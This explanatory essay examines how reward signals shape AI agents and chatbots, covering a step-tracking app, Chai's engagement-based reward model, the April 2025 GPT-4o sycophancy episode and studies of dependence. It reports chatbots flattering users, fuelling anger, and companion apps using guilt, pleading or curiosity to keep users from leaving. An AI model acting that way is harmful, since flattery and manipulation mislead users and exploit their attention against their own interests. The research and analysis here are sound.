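Some researchers have linked self-tracking to anxiety and disordered eating, while others credit it with better sleep and more exercise. A link found in a survey could have several explanations. A tracker might turn a mild worry about weight into an obsession with numbers. Someone who already has an eating disorder also has a strong reason to get a device that counts calories and steps. Perfectionism, or a sport that demands low weight, could lead to both the tracker and the disorder. Researchers could better distinguish these explanations by following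 people from before they get a tracker, and better still by giving trackers to a random half of volunteers, though they would have to exclude or closely monitor those at risk. Even if trackers caused harm, the cause might be seeing the count, which an app can display without a learning agent.

### One day with three agents

In this invented example, a woman who usually walks about 6,000 steps a day wants to reach 8,000. An agent in her phone app can send her a prompt four times a day. The table shows what she might receive in one day from three agents, each with a different reward.

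| Time and situation | Rewarded for steps | Rewarded for app openings | Rewarded for steps, with a rest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00, about to leave for work | "Try getting off the bus a stop early" | "Your sleep score is ready" | "Try getting off the bus a stop early" |
| 13:00, 4,000 steps | "Time for a walk before your next meeting?" | "A friend has just overtaken you" | "Time for a walk before your next meeting?" |
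| 18:00, 8,400 steps and a sore knee | "A short walk would round off the day" | "See how you rank this week" | No prompt |
| 22:00, getting ready for bed | "Only 600 steps to a new record" | "Don't lose your streak" | No prompt |

The agent rewarded for steps does what she wants until she reaches her target. At six o'clock it keeps prompting her, because step 8,401 adds as much to its reward as step 4,001 did. Suppose it estimates that suggesting a walk would add 600 steps on average and have a 30% chance of getting her to open the app, while the message about her rank would add 50 steps and have a 70% chance. The agent rewarded for steps picks the walk, and the one rewarded for openings picks the ranking. With the rest limit, steps beyond 8,000 add nothing to the reward and each prompt subtracts the equivalent of 20 steps, so both messages score −20 and the agent sends nothing.

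The limit works like the brakes that Burr and colleagues suggest for feedback loops, and raises a similar question about who sets it. The same number won't suit everyone. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that fixed daily goals can discourage people and even reduce their activity. A limit of 8,000 steps would frustrate someone training for a marathon and might be too high for someone with a sore knee. She could set it herself in advance, but a person who exercises compulsively might set it far too high or turn it off. The limit also restrains only the agent, so she can still walk until midnight if she wants to.

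### How much depends on the feedback

PEARL, Duolingo and Yahoo's front page all used similar bandit algorithms, but PEARL's learned which messages got people walking, Duolingo's learned which messages got them to complete lessons, and Yahoo's learned which stories they clicked on. This supports the view that an agent's reward matters more than the fact that it learns. The comparison is indirect, because the products, users and messages all differed. A direct test would give people the same app and messages, and randomly vary only whether the agent learned from steps, app openings or steps with a rest limit. Researchers could then compare how far people walked, how often they exercised while injured, and whether they could take a week off without distress.

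Walking is also unusually easy to measure. A phone can't measure how well someone speaks Spanish the way it counts steps, and the woman on the bus may just want a pleasant ride home. For goals like these, the agent has to ask the user. Doherty (2024) tested an exercise app that learns by asking people how satisfied they were after each session. Satisfaction ratings can also mislead, as with the late sleeper who enjoys her extra episode, but they measure something other than use.

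Companies may also have less reason than researchers to reward an agent for increasing users' steps. Suppose a man uses a walking app for three months, gets into the habit of walking to work and then deletes the app because he no longer needs it. He has achieved his goal, but a company that depends on subscriptions or advertising has lost a customer. If the company rewarded its agent for retention instead, the agent would earn more reward by keeping him dependent on its reminders.

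## Chatbots trained on approval and conversation length

A chatbot writes a new reply every time, whereas PEARL, Google's exercise assistant, picked its prompts from a fixed bank of messages. Training a chatbot on engagement can therefore change its tone, its opinions and how much affection it expresses.

Flattery, emotional reliance and compulsive use can each occur without the others, though arguments about training chatbots on approval and conversation length often treat them as one problem. A chatbot flatters users when it praises or agrees with them more than the facts warrant. Users rely on it emotionally when they feel they need it and are upset without it. A man may get flattering replies once a week and forget them within the hour. A widow may rely on a chatbot for company every evening and have no wish to stop. A student may quiz a blunt chatbot about history until three in the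 morning after promising herself she would stop at midnight.

### Picking the reply most likely to get an answer

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company used engagement directly as a reward. In one version, the method works as follows:

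1. The company collects millions of chatbot replies, along with what each user did next.
2. It labels a reply 1 if the user went on to send at least two more messages, and 0 otherwise.
3. It trains a small language model, called a reward model, to predict that label from the reply and the recent conversation.
4. When a user writes something, the chatbot drafts four replies and the app sends the one with the highest predicted score.

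Training changes only the model that chooses between drafts, not the chatbot. Irvine and colleagues present this as a first step towards training the chatbot on the same reward.

Suppose a user writes that she should get some sleep. One draft reply wishes her good night and has a predicted 10% chance of getting two more messages. Another starts a story about a strange thing that happened today and has a predicted 60% chance, so the app sends the story. This happens because the training labels give the same 0 to a good night that sends her happily to bed and a reply so dull that she closes the app.

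In short tests with real users, the best reward models lengthened the average conversation by about 50%. The largest gain in the paper's results is 54%, partly from switching to a different chatbot, although the figure in its summary is up to 70%. The company also followed groups of new users for thirty days. The table compares three reward models with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
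|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% increase would turn 100 returning users into 130. Rewarding only conversation length produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Training on whether users asked for a different reply increased retention more. People usually ask for one because they dislike the first reply, so these requests are a closer measure of satisfaction than conversation length is.

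Every group talked to the same underlying chatbot, so the difference comes from choosing replies by learned engagement scores. However, the company did not ask users whether they had wanted to talk for longer. Irvine and colleagues also excluded conversations of over 100 messages from their averages, because a few very long ones would have made the figures unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The exclusion was statistically reasonable, but compulsive use would probably show up in the conversations it removed.

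### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

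OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an invented example, an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth as much as the main signal, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.78. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to flatter, although only the weight given to approval has changed.

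OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for flattery, and the company decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

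The Decoder, relaying reporting by the *New York Times*, gives a less flattering account of the trial. A version called "HH" internally became the favourite because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing it. If this is right, user behaviour influenced the model twice, since approval served as a reward in training and return visits helped decide which version to release. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues showed that this kind of selection between versions can favour behaviour that training does not reward.

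OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not report a test that changed only the thumbs signal. The episode also mainly concerns flattery, and a few days are too short to show whether anyone came to rely on the model or struggled to stop using it. Flattery may increase use. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* said they would be more likely to return to a flattering model, and they were less willing to repair the personal conflicts they had discussed with it. But their stated intentions after one conversation may not match how often they would return.

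### Assigned chatbots and self-chosen hours

In a longer study by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

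A chatbot design that increases use does not necessarily increase reliance. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those with text. Yet at the end of the study they were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users who had spent the same time with it, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale.

Despite the random assignment, that comparison is not fully fair, because the voice affected how long people talked. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was a keener user than most in the typing group, while six minutes was typical for people talking to the expressive voice. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore partly compares keen users with ordinary ones.

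In the study's most alarming result, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw other people less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, but they didn't randomly assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so those who became lonelier during the study may have talked to it more as a result. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one made people lonelier overall. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. Most participants were far from addicted, and the average score for problematic use after the first week was 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale.

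*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that relied more on random assignment. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, and the colder ones were formal and distant. Over four weeks, 2,028 adults had a short conversation with one version every weekday.

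After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Yet people who used the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. The warmer versions had no clear effect on emotional or social health. A company that trains on ratings from single conversations will overestimate how much people go on liking a warm chatbot and will not notice their growing attachment to it.

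Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. About 23% fitted this pattern, but that alone is weak evidence, because a quarter of people would fit it if both trends were equally likely to go up or down at random. For every 23 people given a warmer version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more developed the pattern. This difference is evidence of reliance rather than compulsive use, since the researchers scheduled the conversations and nobody had to struggle to stop. The researchers also set the warmth themselves, so the trial shows how a warm chatbot affects people, not whether training on engagement would produce one.

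### Companions that resist a goodbye

A chatbot's response to a user who tries to leave bears more directly on compulsive use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested this on six companion apps. A language model played the user in 200 conversations on each app, exchanging four messages with a character before saying goodbye. On the five ordinary commercial apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, pleading, curiosity or similar pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing app called Flourish, had no such replies.

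The researchers then measured how people respond to such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, people read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows four of the replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
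|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the pushier replies made people angry enough to answer back. Many also stayed in the conversation to be polite. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who sent another message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

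In these results, pleading lengthened the conversation but made people want to quit the app, so an agent rewarded for retention could learn to avoid it. The "one more thing" reply lengthened the conversation more and didn't seem to put people off, so an agent rewarded for both conversation length and retention, like Chai's most successful version, could learn to rely on it.

It is still unclear whether the apps learned these tactics in training, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they came instead from developers' instructions or a side effect of adapting the models. Some apps also host characters created by users, who may have made them clingy on purpose. A chatbot trained on novels, as Chai's was, may imitate their dramatic farewells. Chai's low rate is slight evidence that engagement rewards are not the main cause, because Chai had published its engagement reward two years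 earlier, though its system may have changed since. A company could test whether training contributes by saying goodbye to its chatbot before and after each round of training and counting the replies that discourage leaving.

The experiment doesn't demonstrate compulsion either. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have particularly wanted to leave, and a button to end the conversation was always on the screen. Staying for another minute and a half is a small loss of control at most. The effect could matter more for someone who tries to leave at midnight and gets a new reason to stay each time they say goodbye.

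### People who try to quit

Some people report trying to stop and failing. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes online posts by people who call themselves addicted and by people who quit because the chatbot was harming their mental health. Some were still distressed after they stopped. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) finds three patterns in Reddit posts: escaping into role-play, attachment to a companion, and endless questioning that leads from one topic to the next. Endless questioning requires neither flattery nor affection, so a chatbot that stopped flattering people could still be hard to stop using.

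Posts like these are the most direct evidence of compulsive chatbot use, but they can't show how common it is, because people without a problem rarely write about their use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The estimate measures only attachment, so it would not count the student who can't stop asking about history.

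Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own sense of being dependent did not match some existing measures, particularly those based on time. Attachment isn't always harmful. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which people who used companion chatbots more often were more attached to them, and more attached users tended to have greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of self.

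Loneliness can also come before reliance on a chatbot. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in a chatbot "because it feels like I have no one else". This person might have relied on any chatbot that answered kindly, whatever its developer had rewarded in training.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

After the April update, critics accused OpenAI of training for engagement, including the technology writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). OpenAI had already conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

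*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the app is often a sign of success. This is more believable for an assistant than for a video feed, because someone who wants her blood test explained is better off with one clear answer than with twenty messages. Each reply also costs money to produce, so a subscriber who pays a flat fee and chats all night may be less profitable than one who asks two questions a day. Chai had a similar reason to limit people who didn't pay to 70 messages a day. OpenAI also withdrew a model that users had seemed to like.

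But OpenAI also says that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. It often does, but as with feeds, a return visit can also be a sign of dependence. According to The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. In a statement about its business, OpenAI reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes its plans for advertising. Advertising weakens the argument from flat fees, since longer and more frequent conversations leave more room for ads.

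OpenAI's posts on the update and on its aims do not give the weight of each reward signal or make clear whether return visits affect training or only the choice between finished models. Without those details, outsiders have to judge by how the models behave. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score 100 models from various developers, released between 2023 and 2025, for relationship-seeking behaviour. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model was more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial. Training on approval could explain the rise, but so could developers wanting friendlier products.

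In August 2025, OpenAI also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, with a button to keep chatting. It says it will adjust when they appear so that they feel natural and helpful. Someone who means to stop at midnight may be helped most by a reminder they don't want. If OpenAI judged reminders by how few people they annoyed, it might show them mainly to people who were about to leave anyway.
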